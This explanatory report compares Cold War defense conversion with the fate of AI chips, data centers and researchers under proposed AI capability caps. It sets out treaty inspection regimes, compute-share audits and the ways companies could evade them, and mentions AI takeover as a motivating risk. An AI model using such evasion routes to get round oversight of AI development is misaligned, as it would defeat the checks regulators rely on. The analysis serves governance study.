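# What Post-Cold War Defense Conversion Suggests About Reusing AI Chips and Redeploying AI Researchers Under a Capability Cap

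## Capability caps and the defense cuts after 1990

A capability cap is a binding limit on how capable new artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become. If governments or companies adopted one, many of the chips, data centers and specialist researchers now used to build stronger AI would no longer be needed for that work. The closest large precedent is the cuts in military spending that the United States and the Soviet Union began in the late 1980s, as the Cold War ended. Millions of soldiers, engineers and factory workers lost their jobs, and bases, plants and laboratories lost the work they had existed to do. Defense conversion is the usual name for the effort to put these people and places to civilian use.

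### What a cap would forbid

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it, measuring its errors, and adjusting its weights slightly after each batch. Inference is using the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task.

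Both activities use compute, which is computing power for AI. It is measured by the number of chips or by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they perform. The size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (chips that do many multiplications at once) to train and only a few to run. A company with millions of users still needs many GPUs because it runs many copies of its model. During training, the chips must constantly exchange results, so developers put them in large data centers with very fast links. Training is easier to limit than running because a cluster of that size is hard to hide.

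The regime that Barnett analyzes would ban any training run above a set amount of compute. Governments would gather the larger clusters into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the limit, such as work on general-purpose capabilities or on distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites. Companies could still run existing models and train small models or models for narrow, safe purposes. Such a cap would end frontier scaling, the use of ever more training compute to make the most advanced models stronger, but would leave most other uses of the same chips legal.

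Barnett would permit inference only because existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous", a label that includes models able to give substantial help in building a directly harmful one. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well, down to quite small clusters. Unless the research restrictions work, a regulator who wants to hold capability constant must also keep lowering the compute limit, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at a factor of three, a capability needs only a twenty-seventh of the original compute after three years.

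Caps are under discussion in late 2026 because the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 of their employees asked the US government to support international tools for pacing that work, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists two objections, the money already at stake and the fear that a US slowdown would let China take the lead.

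### The size and timing of the drawdown

World military spending peaked in 1987 and reached its low point in 1998, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The American and Soviet declines differed so much that it makes sense to treat them as two precedents.

The American defense cut was large and gradual. The Pentagon's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2002* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense (Comptroller), 2001) shows defense employment falling from 6.92 million people in 1987 to 4.36 million in 1998. That total covers the armed forces, civilian staff and workers in industry, and industry lost the most, about 1.4 million jobs. National defense spending fell from 6.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) to 3.1 percent. *Defense-related employment and spending, 1996–2006* (Thomson, 1998), written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives nearly the same job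 totals but higher shares of GDP, 7.2 percent in 1987 and 4.6 percent in 1996. It uses defense purchases in constant 1992 dollars, so the percentages in the two series are not directly comparable.

According to Thomson's breakdown, defense-related jobs in manufacturing fell by half, from 1.8 million to 0.88 million, while those in services fell by a fifth. About 605,000 of the private-sector jobs lost were indirect jobs at suppliers to the defense contractors.

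The post-Cold War defense cuts were a milder shock to the whole economy than the cuts after Korea and Vietnam. Defense spending fell by 1.5 percentage points of GDP between 1987 and 1993, according to *Reemploying Defense Workers*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (Thomas, Glass and Smith 1993). It had fallen by 4.3 points in three years after the Korean War and by 3.9 points in six years after the peak of the Vietnam War. The Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of Congress, expected the loss of up to 2.5 million defense jobs between 1991 and 2001, or about 0.2 percent of the employed work force each year, with much greater hardship in towns that depended on defense. Pentagon data put the loss over those years at about 1.5 million.

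Official Soviet figures for military spending from before the collapse are nearly useless. The published military budget for 1988 was 21 billion rubles, but a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists puts the real figure at ten times that or more. In 1989 the defense minister still claimed that the military took 3 percent of national product. President Mikhail Gorbachev then admitted to 9 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. US government estimates ranged from 15 to 17 percent.

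The better numbers come from outside sources. In *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers 1998* (2000), the U.S. Department of State estimates Soviet spending in 1988 at $403 billion in 1997 dollars and Russia's in 1996 at $38 billion, but warns that the Russian figures are very rough. Julian Cooper, a specialist on the Soviet economy, gives quite different levels in an appendix to *Military expenditure and arms production* (Sköns, Courades Allebeck and colleagues, 1998): $257 billion for the Soviet Union in 1987 and $24.1 billion for Russia in 1997. Both pairs imply a fall of about nine tenths. The drop is about as large when all the successor states are counted, not just Russia. Sköns and colleagues put their combined spending in 1997 at about a tenth of the Soviet level of 1988.

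Job figures are even less certain. By Cooper's count, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Defense Industry* reports from a talk at Harvard, employment in defense plants fell from 8 million in 1990 to 2.3 million in 1997. Estimates of the Soviet defense work force at its peak range from 6.5 to 14 million, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* (2013), so the number of jobs lost is uncertain by several million.

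| | Around the peak | Around the trough | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US active-duty forces | 2.24 million (1987) | 1.47 million (1998) | 34% | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense (Comptroller) |
| US defense-industry jobs | 3.63 million (1987) | 2.18 million (1998) | 40% | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense (Comptroller) |
| US defense spending, share of GDP | 6.1% (1987) | 3.1% (1998) | about half | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense (Comptroller) |
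| Soviet, then Russian, armed forces | 3.9 million (1988) | 1.3 million (1996) | 67% | U.S. Department of State |
| Soviet, then Russian, spending (1997 dollars) | $403 billion (1988) | $38 billion (1996) | 90% | U.S. Department of State |
| Jobs in Soviet, then Russian, defense plants | 8 million (1990) | 2.3 million (1997) | 71% | Jamestown Foundation |

The State Department's series ends in 1997, and Russia made further sharp cuts in 1998, so Russia's actual low point was lower than the table shows.

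### Where a displaced asset can go

Strictly defined, defense conversion means moving factories, sites, skills or materials from military to civilian use, but politicians have used the term more loosely. President Clinton's 1993 plan set aside $19.3 billion over five years for defense reinvestment and conversion. Thomas and colleagues estimate that about 73 percent of that was for new technology programs and about 2 percent was for the affected communities. A large conversion budget is therefore poor evidence that factories were converted.

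Conversion is also only one of the things that can happen to a plant, a chip or a specialist whose old use has gone.

- Conversion moves the asset to a different use. Gorbachev's plan of 1989 was to shift some defense production to consumer goods, and an AI company under a cap could turn a training cluster over to inference.
- Retention keeps the asset in its field under limits, usually at somebody's expense; for specialists, it means paying them to stay. Soviet policy from 1988 aimed to preserve the military research establishment and its skilled work force, according to *Conversion of Military Industry to Civilian Production in the USSR* (1992), a study for the Pentagon. The AI counterpart is a researcher who stays on permitted projects and sits for regular interviews about them, a form of checking that Barnett discusses.
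- Idleness or scrapping ends the old use and puts nothing in its place. In Russia more than 200 arms plants and research institutes had officially become insolvent by early 1995, as Gaddy (1996), in *No Turning Back*, reports. Under a cap, a state could switch its chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power.
- Leakage takes people, know-how or equipment to the places or projects that the limit exists to keep them from. An unpaid missile designer who joins a foreign weapons program is the Cold War case; the AI cases are smuggled chips and researchers who relocate to a country that refuses inspection.

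An owner's preference among these depends a lot on how much value the asset loses in the move, which economists call its asset specificity.

The categories overlap in practice. For example, the Soviet policy of 1988 was called conversion but was intended as retention. The Pentagon study described the result as easily reversible militarily and wasteful economically. Switching a training cluster to inference raises the same problem, because the chips can still be used for training. Whether the switch counts as giving something up depends on how quickly the owner could undo it and whether anyone else would notice.

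### What the comparison can show

A historical analogy like this is useful for finding mechanisms, typical delays and common failures. One such delay appears in American job figures. Defense spending peaked in 1987, but private-sector defense jobs fell by only 35,000 a year in 1988 and 1989, and then by 207,000 a year from 1990 to 1992, according to Thomas and colleagues. An assessment after two years would have badly underestimated the effect on workers. A government that imposed a cap would therefore have reason to keep monitoring jobs even if few were lost at first.

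The analogy cannot provide probabilities, because there is effectively only one episode to learn from. Even if a tenth of some group of Soviet weapons scientists had gone abroad, we could not infer that a tenth of AI researchers would. The episode's two halves also differed enormously, and the Soviet half coincided with the collapse of the state that employed all the workers involved. AI differs from the defense industries too, and we know in which direction those differences would change the outcome, but not by how much.

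Governments were the arms makers' main customer, so they could stretch out orders or fund a transition, but when they ran short of money, so did the industry. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Russian government paid out about two thirds of its military budget in the first nine months of 1998. By contrast, private investors carry much of the cost of AI, and Axios reports that about 40 percent of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. The first losses from a cap would fall on shareholders and lenders, who would press for any legal use of the chips that brings in revenue, and probably also for a looser cap.

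Another difference is why the old use ends. After 1990, demand for weapons fell. Russia's military acquired about 1,200 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles in 1992 and about 355 in 1997, and tank plants cut production without inspectors having to enforce it. A cap would forbid something that customers still want, perhaps more than before, so cheating and leakage would be more tempting than if demand had fallen. Continued demand would also leave chip owners with a legal market for inference, whereas the tank plants had to find new products and new buyers.

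The two cases also differ in timing. The Pentagon pays for weapons programs slowly, so some contractors keep receiving money for years after a cut. In an extreme case, such as an aircraft carrier, the last payments may come a decade after Congress approves the money. AI chips fall behind newer models within a few years, so an owner who stores them through a long cap may end up with little worth selling. Old chips could still be a concern for anyone enforcing the cap, because each performs as many operations per second as it did when new, and better algorithms would draw more capability from it.

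The last difference is where the skill resides. The defense cuts displaced millions of people, and much of the weapons industries' know-how existed only in their heads and teams. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the AI frontier, which should make them easier to track. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. If models take over the research as well, rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

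## What current proposals would do with the chips and the researchers

No capability cap is in force in December 2026, so proposals are the only guide to what one would displace. They range from waiting a few weeks to closing chip factories, and nearly all give much more detail about hardware than about people.

### A treaty that would keep the chips running

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The two countries would form an Executive Council, and either could veto decisions of the technical body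 that coordinates inspections.

Article IV sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. The technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even if they exceed the ceiling.

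The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute some developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By the draft's figures, a data center with as much computing power as 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would hit the ceiling in under three hours. The largest training clusters would therefore lose almost all of their legal training work, and their owners would need other uses for them.

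Article V would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Governments would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate these clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level at which monitoring starts and two years to reach the ceiling, which is why Scher and colleagues are willing to exempt smaller clusters.

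Private owners would still own their chips. A large data center could stay where it is if inspectors can secure and monitor it. The owner of a small cluster might have to ship the chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Intelligence agencies could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but moving the small clusters could take longer because the receiving sites may first have to expand.

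The main remaining use for these chips would be running existing models. Article VII provides for continuous on-site monitoring through inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. Inspectors could also require slow network links between chips, so that a cluster could serve users but could not train models with 2025 methods. If the technical body could not establish what some chips were being used for, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

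This plan for the chips depends on a judgment that may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, permit inference only because existing models do not seem dangerous enough to need controls on it, and they wrote that in August 2025. A year later, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic and has seen this acceleration firsthand. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict some inference too, which would leave more chips idle than the 2025 draft implies.

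Chip factories would stay open under monitoring. Article VI lets the Executive Council limit total annual output, with room for replacing old chips and for modest growth. Owners could normally sell chips within the coalition but not outside it. They could not just throw away a broken chip, because it would count as a working chip until the technical body certified its destruction, and they would need permission to sell its parts.

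Article VIII restricts work on general-purpose capabilities and distributed training, as Barnett's regime would. It also restricts advances in chip manufacturing and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so the treaty would displace hardware engineers as well as AI researchers. If the technical body prohibits a line of research outright, governments may not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish it. The draft still permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling or robots for specific tasks.

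Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in neighboring fields. They could monitor those people's employment and place auditors inside organizations that used to do AI research. Each government would have to set penalties that deter restricted research. Scher and colleagues consider all this feasible because few people have the necessary skills, and because most researchers want to obey the law and hold a job.

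The draft's commentary acknowledges that the agreement may leave some of these experts unemployed. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, which tried to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for using incentives alongside penalties. It also cites the American recruitment of German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a case of controlling researchers by paying them well. But Article IX itself includes no salary, grant or retraining scheme, so a government that ratified the current text would have to threaten its researchers with punishment but would not have to support them.

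There is also little detail on who would pay for the hardware. The members of the Executive Council would fund the coalition's budget. On compensating chip owners, the commentary cites the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government seize private property if it pays compensation. An appendix suggests that governments buy chips outright, offer cheap electricity to owners who move theirs, and pay a reduced price for broken ones. None of these passages contains a cost estimate or a rule for compensating an owner who keeps the chips but can no longer train on them. President Clinton's 1993 conversion plan had a budget, though little of the money went to the affected communities.

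### Shifting compute from research to customers

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, describes four options the United States could pursue without waiting for a treaty. The simplest is a temporary pause. Each leading company would have to reserve all of its compute for outside customers' inference, and any chips those customers did not need would sit idle. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can safely let some training resume.

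A second option would replace the pause with minimum shares of compute for two uses. A company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute on inference for outside users and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the split.

The company would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. The AI Futures Project requires publication because it doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research. Much work mixes the two, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. Publication makes the distinction less important, because a company that used its safety compute to make models stronger would bear the full cost and then have to share the findings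 with all its competitors.

However, a company might keep its best code and algorithms out of any experiment it had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it on capabilities. It would allow some redactions and raise the share only once the arrangement produced safety results.

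The group also admits to several loopholes. During a full pause, a company could stockpile training data for later, and its engineers could keep making inference more efficient. Under the minimum shares, a company could sell inference to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and then sends the data back. It could also train on its records of customers' conversations. The proposed remedy is for companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, with auditors to check and perhaps harsh penalties for cheating. If that failed, a chip could be doing legal work for a customer while also helping to build the next model, so civilian use does not prove that an AI chip has been converted.

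In November two members of the group put forward a simpler scheme. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. They illustrate it with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
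| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in this example can keep all its chips where they are, but it has to find customers for more than two and a half times as much inference. If all its competitors were doing the same, prices would probably fall.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. In a longer version under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic accounting method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to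 cheat. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent.

The AI Futures Project's two remaining options would not reserve compute for particular uses. One would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The other would set a maximum risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors judge whether a company stays below it.

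Researchers would stay with their employers under all four options, none of which includes anything like the treaty's interviews and job monitoring. They would lose computing power for experiments, or access to the newest models as research assistants. Some would presumably move to safety work, since a company that must devote a quarter of its compute to safety needs people to run the experiments. The companies would resemble a defense contractor that loses its weapons orders but keeps its engineers for other projects.

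### A waiting period instead of a pause

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, does not mention chips or jobs. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic, so some of the people whose work a cap would restrict have publicly asked for the means to impose one.

Amodei also signed it, and has since proposed a much milder plan than the treaty. His September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He specifies that pacing does not mean halting model training. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

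Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He instead proposes legislation that would impose a waiting period. According to the passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company could not, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

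Such a rule would displace very few researchers or chips. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, the chips could still be used for training, and the waiting period by itself would not stop the company from selling the new model to customers. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this so inadequate that it is hardly a slowdown.

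The modeled effects are small too. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with a model that is only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not produce the hoped-for delay of a year or two. All these results come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent.

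### Dismantling the supply chain

Some advocates of a halt would get rid of the hardware. Governments would remove AI chips from data centers and close both the factories that make the most advanced chips and the companies that make the specialized machines for those factories. They would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unregistered chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also monitor the industry's former engineers in case some tried to start again elsewhere.

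The plan would spare a government from having to monitor what everyone does with their chips, or tell training from inference. It is also more practical than it sounds, because a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries control the critical steps. But it gets harder as more chips spread around the world and better algorithms make each one more useful.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying AI chips and closing the factories that make them, but chose monitoring instead. They acknowledge that the main advantage of destruction is delay, since a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its chips and factories, whereas it could move quickly with existing chips. But they think inspectors could track chips and verify their use, and they do not want to lose the benefits of running existing models. Closing whole factories would also do damage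 outside AI, because some of the same manufacturing processes produce other chips, such as those in smartphones.

The choice between the two plans depends largely on how much safe work the chips could still do. If inference on existing models is harmless, destroying the chips wastes much of their value. If the best available models can already do dangerous research, destroying the chips wastes less, and monitoring becomes harder. Destroying them would probably also require larger compensation payments, because owners would have nothing to rent out.

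### How long each plan would last

A company facing a three-month wait would have no reason to sell its chips or dismiss its researchers. A halt of several decades would outlast the chips, which have a useful life of a few years, and many of the researchers' careers.

The draft treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, established agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender its larger clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. Data center owners would therefore risk losing their facilities if their government decided to leave.

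The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a purely American slowdown could last at most a year or so. An international agreement could prolong the slowdown to years and possibly decades, although the unused compute that accumulated might allow very fast progress when the agreement ended. If governments had to impose such an agreement without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time because inspectors could not reliably check how the chips were being used. Chips could therefore go idle at the start of a cap even if everyone intended to convert them to inference.

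A limit could also end once monitoring has improved enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree not to push their models past common limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The limits would hold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Larsen and colleagues think this would help, but they prefer other forms of pacing, partly because developers could game the measure.

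Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement. Most cover only early withdrawal by a state. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organization works out when AI development could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, compared with twelve in the draft treaty. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider began building one.

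Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse on a fixed date would use the time before then to prepare for a bigger effort afterwards. They would have good reason to store chips and keep research teams together, as Soviet planners hoped to do with their military research establishment from 1988. If the limit ends only after a scientific breakthrough that may take decades, holding on to the chips and teams costs more, and owners and researchers are more likely to turn permanently to other work.

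| Plan | Length and exit | Chips | Data centers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Open-ended, possibly decades; ends when alignment and other conditions are met | Owners keep them for inference and small training runs; off if inspectors cannot verify their use; possible limit on output | Large ones stay under inspection; small clusters move to monitored sites | Interviews, job monitoring and penalties; application research stays legal; no guaranteed pay |
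| Full pause (AI Futures Project) | Stopgap until rules for training are ready | All on outside inference or idle | Stay in place, with auditors | Keep their employers; no compute for research |
| Minimum shares (AI Futures Project) | About a year if only the US acts; longer under a treaty | For example 70% outside inference, 25% published safety research, 5% capabilities | Stay in place, with auditors | Keep their employers; some probably move to safety work |
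| Waiting period (Amodei) | 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model; an agency could extend it | Training and inference continue | No change | Continue with the previous model |
| Dismantling | Meant to last; restarting could take a decade or more | Governments buy and destroy them | Lose their AI hardware | Possible monitoring of former chip engineers; no hardware for frontier work |

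## When equipment and skills can be put to another use: the theory

Most of the plans for a cap assume that chips and researchers will still be worth something in permitted work. Economists have a standard way of measuring how much value equipment and skills lose when they are put to another use. They developed it to explain why companies make some things themselves and buy others.

### What an asset loses when it moves

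In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes an asset as specific if its owner cannot redeploy it to other uses or users without losing productive value. The asset may be a machine built for one product, a skill learned in one job, a plant tied to its location, or capacity that a supplier added for a single customer. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) measure this loss by the asset's quasi-rent, which is its value in its present use minus its value in the next best use. If a machine is worth $1 million a year to the company now renting it and $300,000 to the next best renter, its quasi-rent is $700,000 a year.

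Specificity can grow over time, as workers learn things that help them only in their current job. Specificity is also partly a choice, because a company can design a product to need less specialized assets if it accepts worse performance. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) reports that one car plant paid 10 or 15 percent extra for machine tools it could easily reconfigure.

Ramey and Shapiro measured specificity in the defense industry by studying equipment sales at three aerospace plants in southern California that shut down or shrank in the 1990s. The plants had made missiles as well as military or commercial airplanes. For the more expensive equipment at one plant, the owner's records showed the original price, so they could separate the loss due to age from the loss due to specialization and a hurried sale. On average the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement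 cost. The discount was 42 percent for forklifts, 63 percent for machine tools, and 84 percent for profilers, which are machines at least 75 feet long that cut large pieces of wing and fuselage.

They explain the pattern by treating a machine as a bundle of features, some of which are worthless to the new user. For example, one company outside aerospace bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour and rented it for $900 an hour to customers such as architects and bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only low speeds.

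Part of the discount arose because the right buyers were hard to find. Other aerospace companies paid more than outsiders, but they bought only a tenth of the equipment, by value, sold at public auctions, compared with two thirds of that sold in private negotiations. An owner with plenty of cash negotiated sales first and auctioned the rest, while a heavily indebted owner went straight to auction. A cap would affect all the AI companies at once, and those that had borrowed heavily would have the least time to look for good customers. The value of one chip in its next best use is therefore a poor guide to the value of a million chips that must all be put to new uses in the same month.

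The buyer who values a specialized asset most may be one the government wants to exclude. Ramey and Shapiro cite a newspaper report that China illegally obtained weapons-making equipment through people who attended defense-industry auctions.

### What a worker loses

Economists use the term "human capital" for the skills that make a worker productive. Gary Becker, whose 1964 book did much to establish the subject, distinguished general skills, which are useful to many employers, from specific skills, which are useful only to the current one. Later economists found that much of what people learn falls between the two.

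*How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) treats each occupation as a mixture of tasks. Its simplest model has two tasks, analytical and manual, and each occupation puts a weight between 0 and 1 on the analytical one. The distance between two occupations is the difference between their weights. A worker who changes occupation keeps a fraction of their task-specific skill equal to one minus that distance. Moving from a weight of 0.75 to 0.5 preserves 75 percent of the skill, while moving from purely analytical to purely manual work preserves none.

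They then measured how much the tasks of real occupations differ, using surveys of about 30,000 German employees, and followed the careers of more than 100,000 workers between 1975 and 2001. Bakers and cooks do very similar tasks. The most distant move possible in the data was from banker to unskilled construction worker. Displaced workers who found jobs with similar tasks lost 12 percent of their wages, and those who had to move to very distant occupations lost almost three times as much. Among university graduates, task-specific skill accounted for at least 40 percent of wage growth over ten years.

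These percentages describe ordinary German workers, so they should not be used to predict the pay of a former missile designer or AI researcher. But these specialists would probably also lose more pay by moving to work less like their old jobs. This is a problem for anyone drafting a cap, because the jobs closest to the forbidden work, where researchers would lose the least pay, are also where they could most easily continue it. Each neighboring field that a government closes makes cheating harder but pushes researchers into more distant work, where they are more expensive to support and have more reason to emigrate.

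### Six assets compared

The table below roughly applies the measure to both industries. Pretraining, in the last row, is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from very large amounts of data.

| Asset | Next best use | What keeps its value | What loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile plant | Other aerospace work or general metalworking | Forklifts, ordinary machine tools | Very large or very precise machines |
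| Military airfield | Civilian airport, or land for building | Runway and hangars, if the region needs an airport | Weapons storage, hardened shelters |
| Weapons designer | Civilian physics, engineering or software | Mathematics, simulation, laboratory skills | Knowledge of weapon designs and tests |
| AI chip | Inference | Nearly everything, if there are enough customers | Little |
| AI data center | Inference, or ordinary cloud computing | Power supply, cooling, building | The very fast links between chips |
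| Pretraining researcher | Other machine-learning work that the cap allows | Programming, statistics, experience with large clusters | Judgment about how to plan and rescue very large training runs |

A customer who only wants inference would pay little extra for a data center's fast links, just as a customer who only tests at low speeds would pay little extra for the wind tunnel's top speed.

An AI chip is highly specific to AI but not to training, so its quasi-rent is small only if its owner can switch it from training to inference. A cap that also restricted inference would leave owners with much less valuable uses, such as scientific computing.

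Under a cap, the quasi-rent is also roughly what an owner could gain by cheating, ignoring penalties, because customers would still want the forbidden work.

### Guns, butter and AI

Specificity determines what happens to existing assets. Whether society gains or loses by giving up what those assets produced is a separate question. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that arms control and an AI halt differ fundamentally on this second question.

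Goldstein and Salib begin with the trade-off between guns and butter. A country that builds fewer weapons can spend the money on housing, education or health care, so two countries that disarm together become richer and safer. AI is different because the same frontier models have military and civilian uses, and Goldstein and Salib expect the civilian ones to be more important. Advanced AI could speed up science, cure diseases and create immense wealth. Countries that agreed to stop developing it would avoid a dangerous race but give up those benefits, so Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI disarmament is a "nonstarter".

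They propose that the United States and China instead run the world's best AI lab together. A model can be copied at almost no cost, so both countries could have the best one and neither would gain a decisive advantage. The two governments would also have to divide the computing power for inference roughly equally, because chips cannot be copied.

The argument is strongest against a halt that switches everything off, and few of the current plans would do that. Under the draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's pause, people could keep using existing models, and could probably use them more, since chips now used for research would become available to customers. So a cap does produce something like a peace dividend by making inference cheaper and more plentiful. Businesses would also have time to learn to use one generation of models effectively before the next one replaced it.

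But inference on today's models cannot provide the benefits of models that nobody has trained yet, which are the benefits Goldstein and Salib mainly have in mind. The treaty would preserve some of them by allowing specialized systems, such as those for drug discovery. A one-year halt would delay most of the rest by about a year, although a patient who died during that year would never benefit from a delayed cure. A halt of several decades would deprive a whole generation of these benefits.

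Whether that cost makes a halt a nonstarter depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. A reader who agrees, and who thinks a halt would remove most of that risk, could accept all of Goldstein and Salib's claims about AI's benefits and still favor a halt. Goldstein and Salib also fear that a race could lead humans to lose control of AI, but they think a joint lab could develop it more carefully. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can safely build much more capable AI in the near future.

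The guns-and-butter model also makes disarmament look easier than it was. A government that cancels a missile can spend next year's money on hospitals, but the machine tools used to build the missile are of little use to a hospital. Disarmament after 1990 was expected to save money in the future, but it caused heavy losses on existing equipment and skills. An AI cap would have nearly the opposite effect, because existing chips would keep much of their value and the largest losses would be the future models that developers could not build.

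### Easy to convert, easy to convert back

An owner who loses little by moving a chip from training to inference also loses little by moving it back, which can be as simple as loading different software. A missile plant that has sold its profilers and dismissed its engineers would need years to resume production, so converting it reassures a rival, though it is expensive for the owner. Diluting weapons uranium into reactor fuel is similarly reassuring, because somebody would have to enrich it again.

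The economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward call a resource plastic when its user can choose among a wide range of legitimate uses, as *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (Klein, 2007) explains. Plastic assets are difficult to supervise because an outsider who sees an unusual use cannot easily tell whether it is an abuse. A running AI chip is very plastic, so an inspector would have to pick out forbidden training from thousands of legitimate jobs.

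People also differ in how easily they could return to their old work. An engineer who moves from pretraining to safety research at the same company could go back within days. An engineer who has spent five years as a schoolteacher could not return that quickly, partly because the field would have changed and the old team would have scattered.

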